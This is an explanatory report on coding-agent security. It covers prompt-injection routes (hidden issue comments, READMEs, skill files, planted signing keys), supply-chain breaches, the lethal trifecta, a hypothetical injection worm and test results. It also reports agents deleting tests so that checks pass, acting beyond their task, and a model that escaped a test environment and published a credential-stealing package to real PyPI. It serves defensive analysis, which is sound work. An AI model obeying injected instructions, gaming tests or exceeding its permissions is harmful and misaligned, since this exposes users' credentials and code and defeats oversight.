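# Security risks of autonomous coding agents and the case for specification and permission requirements

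## How a coding agent works and what it can reach

A coding agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop and gives it tools for reading files, editing code and executing commands. Earlier AI assistants for programmers suggested the next few lines of code and left the programmer to accept or ignore them. An agent takes a description of a job, finds the relevant files, changes them, runs the tests and can submit the result as a pull request, a proposed set of changes to a shared codebase. Such agents came into common use in the first half of 2025. The most widely used in 2026 are Anthropic's Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor.

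Coding agents raise new security questions because their commands take effect when they run, often with all the access of the person who started the agent, whereas a code suggestion does nothing until someone accepts it. Proposed remedies include asking a person to approve each action, restricting what the agent can technically reach, and writing down exactly what it must do and what requirements its code must meet. Some people want the law to require such measures. How much any of them could help depends on how the agent works.

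### The loop

Anthropic's developer documentation includes an example of a small job. The user types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts", where auth.ts is a file of login code. The model receives that sentence and a list of the tools it can call. A language model can only produce text, so its first reply is a request to run the project's tests. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, runs them and sends back the output, which shows three failures. The model's next request is for auth.ts and its test file, and the harness returns their contents. The model then requests an edit to auth.ts and another run of the tests, and all three pass. Its next reply reports the fix and contains no tool request, which ends the loop.

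Larger jobs repeat the same cycle, and one request from the user could lead to hundreds of tool calls. As Bolin explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026), OpenAI's harness appends the output of every tool call to the prompt, the text that the model works from, and sends the whole prompt back to the model. The user's instructions therefore reach the model in the same stream of text as every file, web page and error message the agent has read. Codex labels each message with a role that indicates how much weight it should have, but such labels can only influence the model's reply, not guarantee it.

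The stream also has a maximum length. When it fills up, the harness replaces older material with a summary, and Anthropic warns in *How Claude Code works* that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost.

The model only requests actions, so the harness can block a request before anything happens. Blocking a request does not end the job, because the model receives the refusal as more text and, according to Anthropic, typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed.

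### What the agent can reach

A developer who starts Claude Code in a project folder gives it access to the project's files, the state of its version history and the terminal. Anthropic says of the terminal, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too."

A developer's work machine typically holds keys to remote servers, configuration files for cloud accounts and project files containing database passwords. Its package manager, the program that downloads and publishes shared code libraries, may store a token that lets the developer release new versions of a library to everyone who uses it. An agent using that machine's command line to repair a login test may therefore also be able to read those secrets, contact outside servers, install software, publish a package or alter a live database. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, an article by Gomes and McPeak from the company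 behind Cursor, describes local agents in a similar position, close to credentials and with access to production systems (the ones real customers depend on).

Many users extend this reach with MCP servers, which connect an agent to outside tools and data through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. Codex's sandbox restricts which files and networks a command can access, but Bolin points out that it covers only Codex's own command tool. Tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits.

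Some of the damage is easy to undo. Claude Code copies each file before editing it, so the user can restore the old version. It cannot undo changes to a remote database or a deployment this way.

The agent has most of this access because it runs under the user's account, not because the task requires it. The operating system checks which account a program runs under, regardless of the program's purpose. Security engineers call such power ambient authority. The opposite principle, least privilege, dates from 1975, when Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder wrote that every program should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". In *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture*, Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues (2026) argue that coding agents routinely violate this principle by inheriting the user's files, credentials and network access, and then treat text from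 repositories and issue trackers as if it were inert.

Hegelich and colleagues connect the danger to the "confused deputy", a problem Norm Hardy described in 1988. Hardy's deputy is a program that serves two masters, carries some authority from each and cannot keep the two apart. A coding agent's two masters are the person who started it and whatever document or tool description it last retrieved. A command prompted by either one reaches the operating system with the developer's full authority.

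A hosted agent works on a copy of the repository on a cloud machine, away from the developer's home folder and saved keys. It can reach what someone has connected to that machine. A botched command may damage only the disposable machine, but the agent may still be able to leak the repository or push bad code to it. Hosting also lets the vendor lock some settings. In Anthropic's cloud sessions, for example, a settings file inside a repository cannot turn off the permission checks.

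Agents also run in automated build systems, the servers that test each proposed change and often deploy the approved ones. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, warns in its *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* that review bots in these systems act on pull requests while holding secrets that belong to the whole organisation. On a public project a stranger can open a pull request, and no one is present to question what the bot does next. Anthropic advises using the mode without permission prompts only in build systems, containers and other isolated environments. That advice is sound only for a build job that holds nothing valuable, because an agent on a server with deployment credentials can still harm the company's customers even if it can't reach the developer's laptop.

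### How much people let agents do alone

Harnesses let users choose how many of an agent's actions need approval, from all of them to none. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes most of this range. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before most file edits, shell commands and network requests. A looser setting lets it edit, move and delete files inside the project without asking. In auto mode, a second model, called an approval classifier, reviews actions in place of the user. A mode for build systems never asks, and blocks any action that would have needed a prompt unless someone approved it in advance. The "bypass permissions" mode runs almost everything immediately, and Anthropic tells users to use it only in containers and virtual machines where the agent cannot damage the host.

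During 2026, the usual default shifted toward having software, rather than a person, make most of these decisions. On August 14, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and Team plans, and later versions extended that default to interactive sessions on nearly every plan. Cursor has made its own classifier the default for new users.

Many users had already turned off some or all approval prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that 25% of interactive sessions started with permissions bypassed, and that 62% of users had either used that mode or told the harness to stop asking about shell commands. By June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule to allow some shell commands. Only 5% allowed every command outright, but another 43% had rules allowing interpreters such as Python, which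 is nearly as permissive because an interpreter can run any program it receives. Anthropic published these numbers to justify replacing approval prompts, so it had a reason to present manual approval as ineffective, but the numbers come from usage data rather than self-reports.

Developers report more caution in surveys. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), a poll of 1,100 developers and other professionals in late April, found that 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot and that 60% block unapproved system changes. Part of the gap must come from the different populations, since Stack Overflow asked about agents in general and Anthropic counted users of one product. Some of it may come from the interpreter rules, because a developer who once allowed all Python commands could still honestly report rarely letting the agent run on autopilot. The Decoder's *AI agents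 are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an account of research by Anthropic, reported that new users fully auto-approve about 20% of sessions and that experienced users give the agent more autonomy.

These habits matter more as more people use agents. JetBrains surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July and found that 90% used agents at work at least weekly and 68% daily (*AI Coding Agents*, 2026). Claude Code's share rose from 18% in January to 39%, and Codex's from 3% to 16%. Stack Overflow reported a lower figure for any use of agents at work, 59%, up from 31% in 2025, but its respondents included students, researchers and executives. Developers in the JetBrains survey estimated that agents had written about 47% of their previous month's code unaided, and about 22% of them put the share above 80% (*How Much Code Do Developers Really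 Let Agents Write?*, 2026).

Public code shows the same trend without relying on self-reports. In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) searched 128,018 GitHub projects for traces of coding agents and estimated that between 22.20% and 28.66% had adopted them. That share has more than doubled since late 2025, according to Anthropic. *Agentic Very Much!* (2026) found that agents were "already ubiquitous" in newly created projects and had built a large proportion of those projects almost entirely.

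The users are also no longer all programmers. Codex had more than 5 million weekly users by June, and OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) put the share of knowledge workers other than developers at about 20%. By October, Codex and ChatGPT for Work together had over 40 million, according to 机器之心's *Tibo的Codex翻盘记* (2026), though that figure includes plenty of use unrelated to code. Many of these people would have trouble judging a shell command even if the harness showed it to them.

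### Four routes to harm

Harm can begin with prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the agent will read, such as a bug report, a project's documentation or an error message. The model then treats those instructions as if they came from the user. In OWASP's example, a developer asks an agent to fix a numbered issue, but an attacker wrote the text of that issue.

A compromised tool can run an attacker's code even when the model misreads nothing and the agent does exactly what the developer asked. For example, the login tests may depend on a package that an attacker controls, or an MCP server may change its behaviour after the user has approved it.

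An agent can also exceed its task with no attacker present, by acting on the wrong object or doing more than the job required. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested this with 69 kinds of routine operations work, such as deleting stale branches and rolling back releases. They varied how clearly each instruction stated the action, the target and the stakes, and ran the agents in isolated containers with approval switched off. Across five combinations of agent and model, the agent crossed at least one boundary in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which it acted. Most of the instructions were vague by design, so these figures measure how agents handle ambiguity, not how often they cause accidents in ordinary work.

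Defective code is the slowest way for an agent to cause harm. An agent can keep to its task and touch only the right files, but write login code with a flaw that lets an intruder in. The damage comes weeks or months later, on machines the agent never had access to, so a sandbox around the agent doesn't prevent it.

### Permission and specification

A permission states what an agent may do. A specification states what the agent must do (a task specification) or how the program it writes must behave, precisely enough for someone to check the result against it.

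Suppose the developer with the failing login tests lets the agent edit anything in the project folder but forbids it to use the production database. The specification requires the code to reject expired sessions, and one of the tests checks this. The agent might make the tests pass by deleting that test, a habit that OWASP lists among the known failures of coding agents. The agent has permission to do this because the test file is in the project folder, but the login code still accepts expired sessions. Alternatively, the agent might find a database password in a configuration file, query real customer records to reproduce the bug, and then write a correct fix. The code would then meet its specification, but the agent would have used the production database without permission.

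Permissions and specifications also need different checks. A harness can compare an action with a permission before the action runs. Checking code against its specification requires examining the code, because a log of the agent's commands can't show whether the login code still accepts expired sessions. Even a mathematical proof that the login code is correct would not show what the agent did with the customer records.

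A restriction that a user states in conversation may not last, though users often assume it will. In Claude Code's auto mode, telling the agent "don't push" leads the classifier to block pushes. But the classifier rereads the conversation each time it checks an action, so the restriction can be lost when the harness summarises older messages. Anthropic advises anyone who needs a hard guarantee to write a deny rule, which the harness stores outside the conversation.

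In an incident inside Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and it tried to use a cloud role with full administrative control. Anthropic reports that the classifier detected the mismatch between the request and the role and blocked the action. The classifier could compare the action with the words "read-only" and "billing", but many instructions are less specific. Ji and colleagues adopt the idea, from a US government standard for access control, that a safe decision requires knowing the action, the object and the environment. The instruction "Delete the old branch" specifies the action, but the agent has to guess which branch is meant and whether anyone else is using it.

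## Hostile instructions in the material an agent reads

An agent may delete the wrong branch because its user was vague. In a prompt injection, an attacker supplies the misleading instruction. Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that he named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack in which a visitor to a website types database commands into a form field and the database runs them.

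Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns against expecting a similar fix for language models. He writes that a model does not distinguish instructions from data. It only predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far. Developers can train a model to favour its user's instructions, or mark which passages are data, but both methods try to add a distinction that the technology lacks. He therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

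### How a model tells who is speaking

Harnesses attach role labels, such as user or tool output, to messages so that the model can determine whose instructions to follow. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how much those labels affect the model's internal activity. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different role labels and trained a simple classifier to detect the label from that activity. Since the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only from the label's effect.

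They then applied the classifier to gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, as it processed a short conversation about gardening. The classifier identified passages of the model's own reasoning as reasoning with an average probability of 85% when the labels were correct, 83% when there were no labels, and 85% when the whole conversation was labelled as user text. The style of the writing determined how the model represented those passages, and the labels made almost no difference.

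This confusion also predicted which attacks would work. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out private data, the success rate rose from 2% where the confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

A low success rate for injected commands can be misleading, because a model may resist them for different reasons. If it recognizes that a command is part of a web page, it would be protected however the attacker phrased the command. If it resists only because the command resembles attacks from its training, it has little protection against an unfamiliar one. In Ye and colleagues' agent tests, on models from 2025, ordinary injections succeeded at most 2% of the time on every model but one. When the researchers added text that imitated a more trusted role, success rose to between 56% and 70%. Those models had apparently learned what common attacks look like without learning to track where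 text came from.

### Why repositories are a hard case

A coding agent has to follow some of the commands it reads to do much of its work, whereas a model that summarises news articles could safely ignore them all. A README, the file that introduces a project, normally lists packages to install and commands to run, and a developer who asks an agent to set up the project wants it to follow those instructions. *You Told Me to Do It* (2026), a study of how instructions in such files can leak private data, points out that agents treat READMEs as authoritative and also follow the links in them. The hostile text may therefore be a page or two away from the file the developer checked.

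*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) lists other places where an attacker can put instructions. Many projects contain an AGENTS.md file of instructions for the agent, which the harness loads automatically. Skill files, which are reusable prompts for particular jobs, serve a similar purpose. Source code comments and the output of any command can also carry instructions. In the login example, a hostile test could pass or fail as normal and print a message for the agent along with its result.

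An agent's owner often doesn't know who wrote the text it reads. On GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, a project's maintainers write its README, and visitors' agents read it. Anyone with an account can write issues and pull requests, which the maintainers' agents read. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, expected most attacks to appear in issues and pull requests, since the maintainers' agents often hold a token that can change the repository.

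A search of about 143 million public issues, pull requests and comments looked for text that GitHub does not display to people but that an agent receives in full. Filtering and manual review left 2,281 cases of hidden text addressed to AI agents. Only 43 were attacks. Two thirds of the cases came from projects that used hidden notes to coordinate their own agents, a practice that grew fivefold in four months. Removing all text addressed to agents would break those projects' systems, but leaving the notes in place is also risky because anyone who can comment can forge one. In ten projects, such notes recorded approvals or skipped checks.

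### From a bug report to a leaked token

One of the 43 attacks appeared in July 2026 in the public repository of Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the command line. Someone filed what looked like an ordinary bug report about a crash on startup, but it contained a hidden comment addressed to the AI agent that the project used to find duplicate reports. The comment was disguised as a maintenance notice and contained an instruction to run a command that would expose the access token of the job the agent was running in.

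An attacker can do this without breaking into anything, because filing an issue can start the agent automatically. The harness puts the raw text of the issue into the prompt, next to the maintainers' instructions about finding duplicates. That text includes the hidden comment, which a maintainer who opens the issue on GitHub does not see. If the model mistakes the comment for part of its task, it requests the command, and the harness runs it if the maintainers have given the agent a shell, as many do for other reasons. The attacker then collects the token from wherever the job publishes its results and can do anything the token allows.

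Nakibly and Babo found about one attack per 3.3 million items. More than half of the attacks targeted agents that sort a project's issues, review its code or work in its build system. One in five named the target agent's real tools or output fields, so the attacker must have studied the project's configuration. The census covered only hidden text, so it missed visible instructions, which are harder to tell from genuine documentation.

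### The lethal trifecta

Willison warns users who combine tools that an attacker could steal their data if an agent has access to private data, reads content that the attacker could have written, and can send information out. He calls this combination the lethal trifecta. His example is an MCP server for GitHub that could read public issues, open private repositories and create pull requests. An outsider could file a public issue telling the agent to copy material from a private repository into a pull request that the outsider could read.

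Hostile instructions can make an agent leak private data only if the agent has access to that data, reads untrusted text, and can send information out. Removing any one of these conditions prevents the theft, but each is difficult to remove from a coding agent. The code itself may be private, the agent reads packages and error messages that strangers wrote, and outgoing channels are easy to overlook. Even a request to load an image can carry stolen text to the server that hosts it.

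An attacker can also do serious harm without stealing data. Bouras and colleagues describe a planted message, printed during a test run, that tells the agent a signing key has changed and gives it a new one to put in the login code. Login systems use signing keys to mark access tokens as genuine. The attacker knows the new key, so they can forge tokens and log in as anyone once the change is live. The agent needs only permission to edit the project's code, not secrets or an internet connection. Keeping untrusted text away from the agent would prevent both this attack and one that injects an instruction to delete files, but removing private data or outgoing connections would prevent neither.

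### What the tests have measured

*Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested Cursor and GitHub Copilot with models from the first half of 2025. Its system, AIShellJack, inserted 314 malicious instructions, one at a time, into rule files, which developers download to tell an agent how to write code for a particular language. The agent then received a routine request to tidy up a codebase according to the rules. The researchers switched on automatic approval and ran each test once.

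When Cursor chose its own model, it carried out between 66.9% and 84.1% of the attacks, depending on the project. The lowest rate for any combination of editor and model was 41.1%, for Copilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro. In Cursor, 83% of the attacks meant to damage or disrupt the system succeeded, as did 62.7% of those meant to give the attacker lasting access. The researchers counted partly completed commands as successes, but about 90% of the successes they checked by hand were complete.

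These figures are now routinely cited as evidence of the danger, but the products they describe have since changed a great deal. The test design also favoured the attacker, because a rule file consists of instructions and the user had told the agent to follow it. The results depended on wording as well, since changing only the text around 20 of the instructions reduced the number of successes from 19 to none.

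Newer models resist far more of the instructions attackers actually write. When Nakibly and Babo replayed their 43 real attacks against five models, four carried out none of them. The fifth, a small and fast model, carried out 19%, but none once the researchers had stripped the hidden comments from the text.

The strongest published result for current agents comes from tests of Claude Code and Codex that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs and published in August 2026. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 injection scenarios, kept them from Anthropic and ran each one ten times. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm in real use, such as data theft or financial fraud. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, which combines its approval classifier with a scan of incoming text for hostile instructions.

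The attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex, 5.83% of the time with Codex's automatic reviewer on and 19.03% with it off. OpenAI released a new version of the reviewer shortly before Anthropic published, which could change the 5.83% figure.

Most of Claude's resistance in this test came from the models themselves. Without auto mode, the average success rate was only 0.09%, or about two successes in 2,160 attempts if each of the three models faced all 720. The test therefore shows little about what auto mode adds for Claude, because there were almost no successful attempts for it to block.

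The scenarios also differed from ordinary coding work. The agents used a browser integration that Trajectory Labs had built, and many of the harms, such as phishing for passwords, are more typical of web browsing than of work in a repository. The attackers had refined their attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so the attacks were unfamiliar to every model in the test but not adapted to any of them. This limitation is important because earlier research that Ye and colleagues cite reported that attackers who can adapt often reach success rates near 100% against models with nearly perfect benchmark scores.

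### How much zero successes can prove

The true success rate can be above zero even when no attempt in a test succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no success in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). At any higher rate, n attempts would produce at least one success more than 95% of the time.

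The bound is about 0.4% if all 720 runs count as independent tests. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and repeated runs of the same scenario are not independent. If a given attack always works or never works against a given model, the nine repeats add no information, so there are only 72 independent tests and the bound rises to about 4%. Models vary somewhat from run to run, so the most defensible bound lies between the two.

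Even at the lower figure, an attacker who can try many times could succeed. If an attack works 0.4% of the time and 500 agents encounter it independently, the chance that at least one obeys it is about 87%. The true success rate could be far below either bound.

Both bounds apply only to attacks like the ones in the sample. The security researcher Johann Rehberger showed why this limit matters later in August, when he got Claude Code, with Opus 5 in auto mode, to run his code on the user's machine after a request to summarise a web page, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*. Each step of the attack looked harmless on its own. The three variants he tried each worked in three or four out of five runs.

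Three successes in five runs are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%, and Rehberger called his results representative of a motivated attack "but not comprehensive". Still, these runs are enough to rule out a rate of 0.4% or 4% for this attack.

Anthropic told Rehberger that the behaviour was working as designed. In his paraphrase, the company described auto mode as a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier, "not a security guarantee".

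Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, at first treated the attack as a prompt injection. He later accepted a reader's objection that the model had never obeyed an instruction from the website, and that the attacker had instead exploited the agent's environment. Rehberger's result therefore doesn't contradict the Trajectory Labs finding about injected instructions. But this distinction doesn't protect a developer whose machine runs the attacker's code.

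### Better models or less access

Some people at Anthropic think the problem is close to solved. Cat Wu, who works on Claude Code, said in July that the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack". After the test results came out, Wu's colleague Thariq Shihipar wrote that the announcement should have been titled "defeating the lethal trifecta". The trend gives their view some support, since attacks that usually worked in 2025 now rarely work on the best models, and the real attacks on GitHub mostly fail. If this continues, attackers will need more skill and more attempts for each success, and many will give up.

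Willison doubts that this is enough, and has predicted a disaster with coding agents. In his reply to the announcement, he asked for more independent confirmation and described an attack that he thought no version of auto mode could stop. In the attack, a package's documentation includes an instruction to fetch some files with a helper program before running the tests, and the helper program is malicious. The instruction looks like thousands of legitimate ones, and the user would want the agent to follow it if the helper were safe. A model that could perfectly separate the user's words from the package's documentation would still have to decide whether to trust the helper.

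Security engineers also use a stricter standard than most developers of AI models. Willison argued in 2025 that a filter that catches 95% of attacks would get "a failing grade" in web security, since an attacker can keep trying until something gets through. David C argues from the design of language models that developers should assume an attacker will sometimes control the model, and should limit what it can do with safeguards that don't depend on a model's judgement. He endorses a rule from an online discussion involving Willison: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Under this rule, an agent that reads a stranger's bug report could do only what the stranger could do.

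*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 142 studies of AI-assisted programming and found that most defences rely on a model's judgement, while the risk grows with the agent's authority.

Bouras and colleagues gave each agent only the permissions that its part of a repair job needed, and fixed the limits for the whole job before any agent read the repository. The injected action ran in 3 of 75 attempts, compared with 33 to 47 under three looser arrangements. The restricted agents still completed 68 of 75 repairs, against 68 to 72 for the others. The experiment covered only five small Python tasks, so the limits could interfere more with larger jobs.

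The case for restricting access is stronger for an agent that can reach valuable systems. Better models reduce the number of successful attacks, but nobody can test a model against an attack nobody has thought of yet. A limit on access works even when the model fails to recognise the attack. Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode does not eliminate risk, and still recommends that people review important changes to production systems themselves.

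Restricted access can't replace a model that resists manipulation, because an attacker can misuse whatever access remains. An agent repairing the login code needs permission to edit it, and the same permission would let the agent insert the attacker's key.

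## Tampered packages, extensions and build systems

An agent that ignores every hostile instruction can still run hostile code, because strangers wrote most of the code it runs. A typical program relies on hundreds of packages from public registries such as npm (for JavaScript) and PyPI (for Python). Packages depend on other packages, and many run a script during installation. A developer who installs a package therefore trusts its maintainers, the maintainers of all its dependencies, the systems that built it and the servers that deliver it. In a supply-chain attack, an attacker takes over one of these and can then reach everyone who relies on it.

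Such attacks are older than coding agents, but agents install far more code than anyone is likely to review. Adebayo (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*, reports measurements by Bloom Security, which sells protection against malicious packages. Agents installed about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer and close to 350 on some developers' machines, not counting those packages' dependencies.

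Agents also load add-ons that older supply chains didn't have, such as skill files and the plugins that bundle them with MCP servers. Agents are meant to follow the instructions in skill files, as they are with rule files. A skill file can contain harmful instructions in plain English, which scanners built to find malicious code often miss. *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a test by Yang and colleagues of 2,826 hostile skill files. The attacks worked about 96% of the time on Gemini CLI and 72% to 74% of the time on Alibaba's Qwen Code.

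Estimates of how many public skills are dangerous depend on what counts as dangerous. Trent (2026), in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, cites two studies. The security company Snyk found a critical problem in 13.4% of the skills it examined, while a later analysis of nearly 100,000 skills confirmed 157 as malicious, or fewer than one in 600. Snyk's figure includes careless mistakes such as exposed passwords, so the second figure is a better guide to the number of attackers.

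### The Cursor marketplace breach

In October 2026 an attacker replaced a coding agent's own software. The attack began at Fireworks, a company that trained and ran AI models for Cursor. Cursor had given Fireworks a key to a store of coding-agent traces (records of past sessions). According to Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, Fireworks exposed the key and an attacker used it to copy the traces. In *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, Greig (2026) reported that Fireworks suffered two breaches that month.

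The key was read-only, but a trace can contain whatever the agent read during the session. A few traces contained working credentials that nobody had removed. The attacker used them to get into online tools that Cursor's staff used, and found more credentials there. One of those gave access to the cache from which Cursor's marketplace delivers extensions to its editor.

On October 29, the attacker put altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in that cache, where they were available for roughly 11 hours, from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time. Cursor's *Security notice*, published the same day, explains that the extension tried to give the attacker lasting login access to the user's machine. This failed on most machines because the malicious code contained errors and lacked administrator rights. The code still added the attacker's login key, sent the attacker details of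 the machine and installed scripts that could keep running after the user removed the extension.

According to the notice, at most 5,000 users were affected. Cursor worded this more carefully in its November 13 update, saying that at most 5,000 people had requested the cached versions and "potentially received" the altered one. The figure is therefore an upper limit on exposure, not a count of compromised machines. Cursor also reported that the attacker had reached archived source code and some customer support data, and that the last activity it had seen, on November 1, was blocked. It found no tampering with its own app or any other extension.

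According to *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026), outside researchers found the attacker's code at the start of the extension's main file. The code could run when the editor loaded the extension, before Claude received any input. The attack didn't involve deceiving a model, so even perfect resistance to prompt injection would have made no difference. Approval prompts wouldn't have helped either, because code inside the extension doesn't need the agent's permission to run.

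Checks at the registry also missed the change, because the altered copies never passed through Open VSX, the public registry that Cursor's marketplace draws on. Its operator, the Eclipse Foundation, had announced automatic scanning of new extensions a year earlier in *Open VSX security update, October 2025* (2025). To catch a change made after the registry's checks, the editor itself would have to check each download against a signature that only Anthropic could produce.

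### Plugins that agents failed to verify

Plugin marketplaces can guard against swapped code by pinning a reviewed plugin to one exact snapshot, identified by a 40-character code called a commit hash. *Plugin4Shell*, published in September 2026 by AIR, a company that sells security for agent add-ons, showed that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI all requested the pinned snapshot but never checked that they had received it. Anyone who controlled a plugin's repository could make the request return different code, and the agent would still report a clean install.

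Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, so the swap could reach someone who had installed a harmless plugin months earlier and done nothing since. Even careful review offered no protection, because the plugin ran different code from what had been reviewed.

*Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes a one-line fix in which the agent compares the downloaded code on disk with the pin and stops if they differ. By September 21, Anthropic and OpenAI had fixed their agents. Microsoft had not yet fixed Copilot, and Google declined to fix Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product. AIR argues that a marketplace can't fully solve the problem, because the agent turns the pin into code. AIR sells its own marketplace, but its argument follows from the fact that the error was in the agents.

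### Agents as tools and as entry points

In August 2025 an attacker used a stolen publishing token to release altered versions of Nx, a JavaScript build tool, on npm. Unlike the Cursor breach, this attack made use of an agent's abilities. The installation script looked for AI command-line tools already on the machine, including Claude Code and Gemini CLI, and started them with their permission checks off to search for files worth stealing. The script then posted what it had collected to public repositories under the victims' GitHub accounts.

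The malware was already running with the user's access before it used the agents, and it could have searched the disk without them. An agent that refused to help would therefore have limited the theft but not prevented it.

Another attacker used the same method through an extension for Trivy, a security scanner. VPN Central's *Aqua Trivy Extension Hit by AI-Powered Supply Chain Attack* dates the two altered versions to February 27 and 28, 2026. Pillar Security found that the extension silently started every major coding agent on the machine in its most permissive mode and asked each one to collect login keys. Earlier in the same campaign, the attacker had replaced a project's instruction file to turn the project's Claude Code reviewer against it. Claude Code refused within 82 seconds, and Pillar Security considers this the only control in the campaign that stopped an attack as it happened.

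An agent was the entry point in an attack on Cline, an open-source coding tool. Cline's maintainers used Claude to sort new GitHub issues, and their build system copied each issue's title into the prompt. In February 2026 the security researcher Adnan Khan showed that a stranger could use an issue title to make this agent run code. The sorting job had no publishing token, but it shared a file cache with the release job, which did. About a week after Khan published, someone used a stolen token to release an altered version of Cline's command-line tool on npm. It stayed up for about eight hours and installed another agent, OpenClaw, on users' machines. OpenClaw is legitimate software, so the harm was small, but the attacker could have installed malware instead.

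Cline's setup was not unusually careless. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* reports that researchers tested Anthropic's, Google's and OpenAI's agents in the companies' own repositories. In Anthropic's case, text in a GitHub issue led to code execution and exposed credentials for GitHub and for Anthropic's models. The companies shipped similar default settings to customers, who could inherit the weakness. Anthropic has since issued several patches.

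The Cline case also shows why removing secrets from an agent's own job may not be enough. Any later job that trusts a file the agent could change has to count as within the agent's reach.

### Package names that models invent

Language models sometimes produce plausible names for packages that don't exist. An attacker can register one of these names, and the next agent to produce it installs the attacker's code. This attack, which security researchers call slopsquatting, doesn't require breaking into an existing package.

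Joseph Spracklen and colleagues made the best-known measurement of how often models recommend packages that don't exist, using models from 2024 and earlier. The share of recommended packages that did not exist was at least 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open models. When the researchers repeated prompts that had produced invented names, 43% of the names came back in all ten repeats, so an attacker could predict which ones to register.

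Those percentages are too old to use as current rates. Today's agents can look up a package before installing it, and an install command fails if the name is unregistered. But the lookup no longer protects once an attacker registers the name, because the package then exists.

An accident in July 2026 showed how quickly a malicious package with a new name can reach other systems. Trent recounts that Anthropic was testing Claude Mythos 5 in a fictional environment whose setup instructions mentioned a Python package that didn't exist. The isolation had failed, and the model created the package, added credential-stealing code and published it on the real PyPI. In about an hour, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. At least one was a security company's scanner, so the number doesn't show how many developers would have installed it.

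The bad name can also come from the editor instead of the model. Koi, a security company, registered a harmless placeholder for a database extension that AI-powered editors were recommending. Cybersecurity Help's *AI-powered VS Code forks expose developers to extension supply chain risks* reports that the placeholder was installed more than 500 times. Cursor, Windsurf and Google have since fixed their editors.

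### A worm that publishes itself

Many developers publish packages as well as install them, so one victim's machine can infect others. In *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*, Willison (2026) describes the worst case as a prompt injection worm that "adds itself to the Python or NPM packages that person has access to". An agent installs an infected package and reads an instruction hidden in it. It then uses its owner's publishing rights to release a new version of the owner's package containing the same instruction. Agents that install that version repeat the process.

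Suppose N agents install a poisoned release before the registry removes it, a share q of them obey the instruction, and a share p of those can publish a package. Each infected publisher then infects R = N × q × p others on average. The worm grows only if R is above 1, and it dies out if R stays below 1.

If q is 0.4%, the lower of the two upper bounds from Trajectory Labs' 720 failed attacks, and one agent in ten can publish, each poisoned release would have to reach more than 2,500 agents for the worm to keep spreading. Popular packages could reach that many within hours, but most packages couldn't. An ordinary worm that runs from an installation script doesn't have to persuade a model, so q is close to 1 and just over ten installations would be enough. These figures are averages, and a single infected maintainer of a very popular package could revive a worm that was dying out.

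This difference may explain why the worms seen so far use ordinary code. Trent describes a case that Mandiant, a Google-owned security company, reported in September 2026. An attacker hijacked a live session with an AI coding assistant at a software company, and the assistant recommended a poisoned package. After someone installed it, malware stole the company's GitHub credentials. The attacker then released Shai-Hulud, a conventional malware worm that copied itself through about 100 internal repositories and poisoned a package that the company published. Related malware also writes itself into Claude Code's settings, so it runs at the start of each session even after the user deletes the package.

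Willison's worm needs every step below to succeed, so a defender can stop it at any of them.

| What the worm needs | What would stop it |
|---|---|
| The agent installs a new, poisoned release | A waiting period for new releases, or a list of approved versions that the agent verifies |
| The agent obeys the instruction, or an installation script runs | A model that resists injection, with installation scripts turned off |
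| The agent can use a publishing credential | A sandbox that contains no publishing tokens |
| The registry accepts the new version | A person who confirms each release on a separate device |
| Other agents install it before its removal | Scanning and fast removal by the registry, plus the same waiting period |

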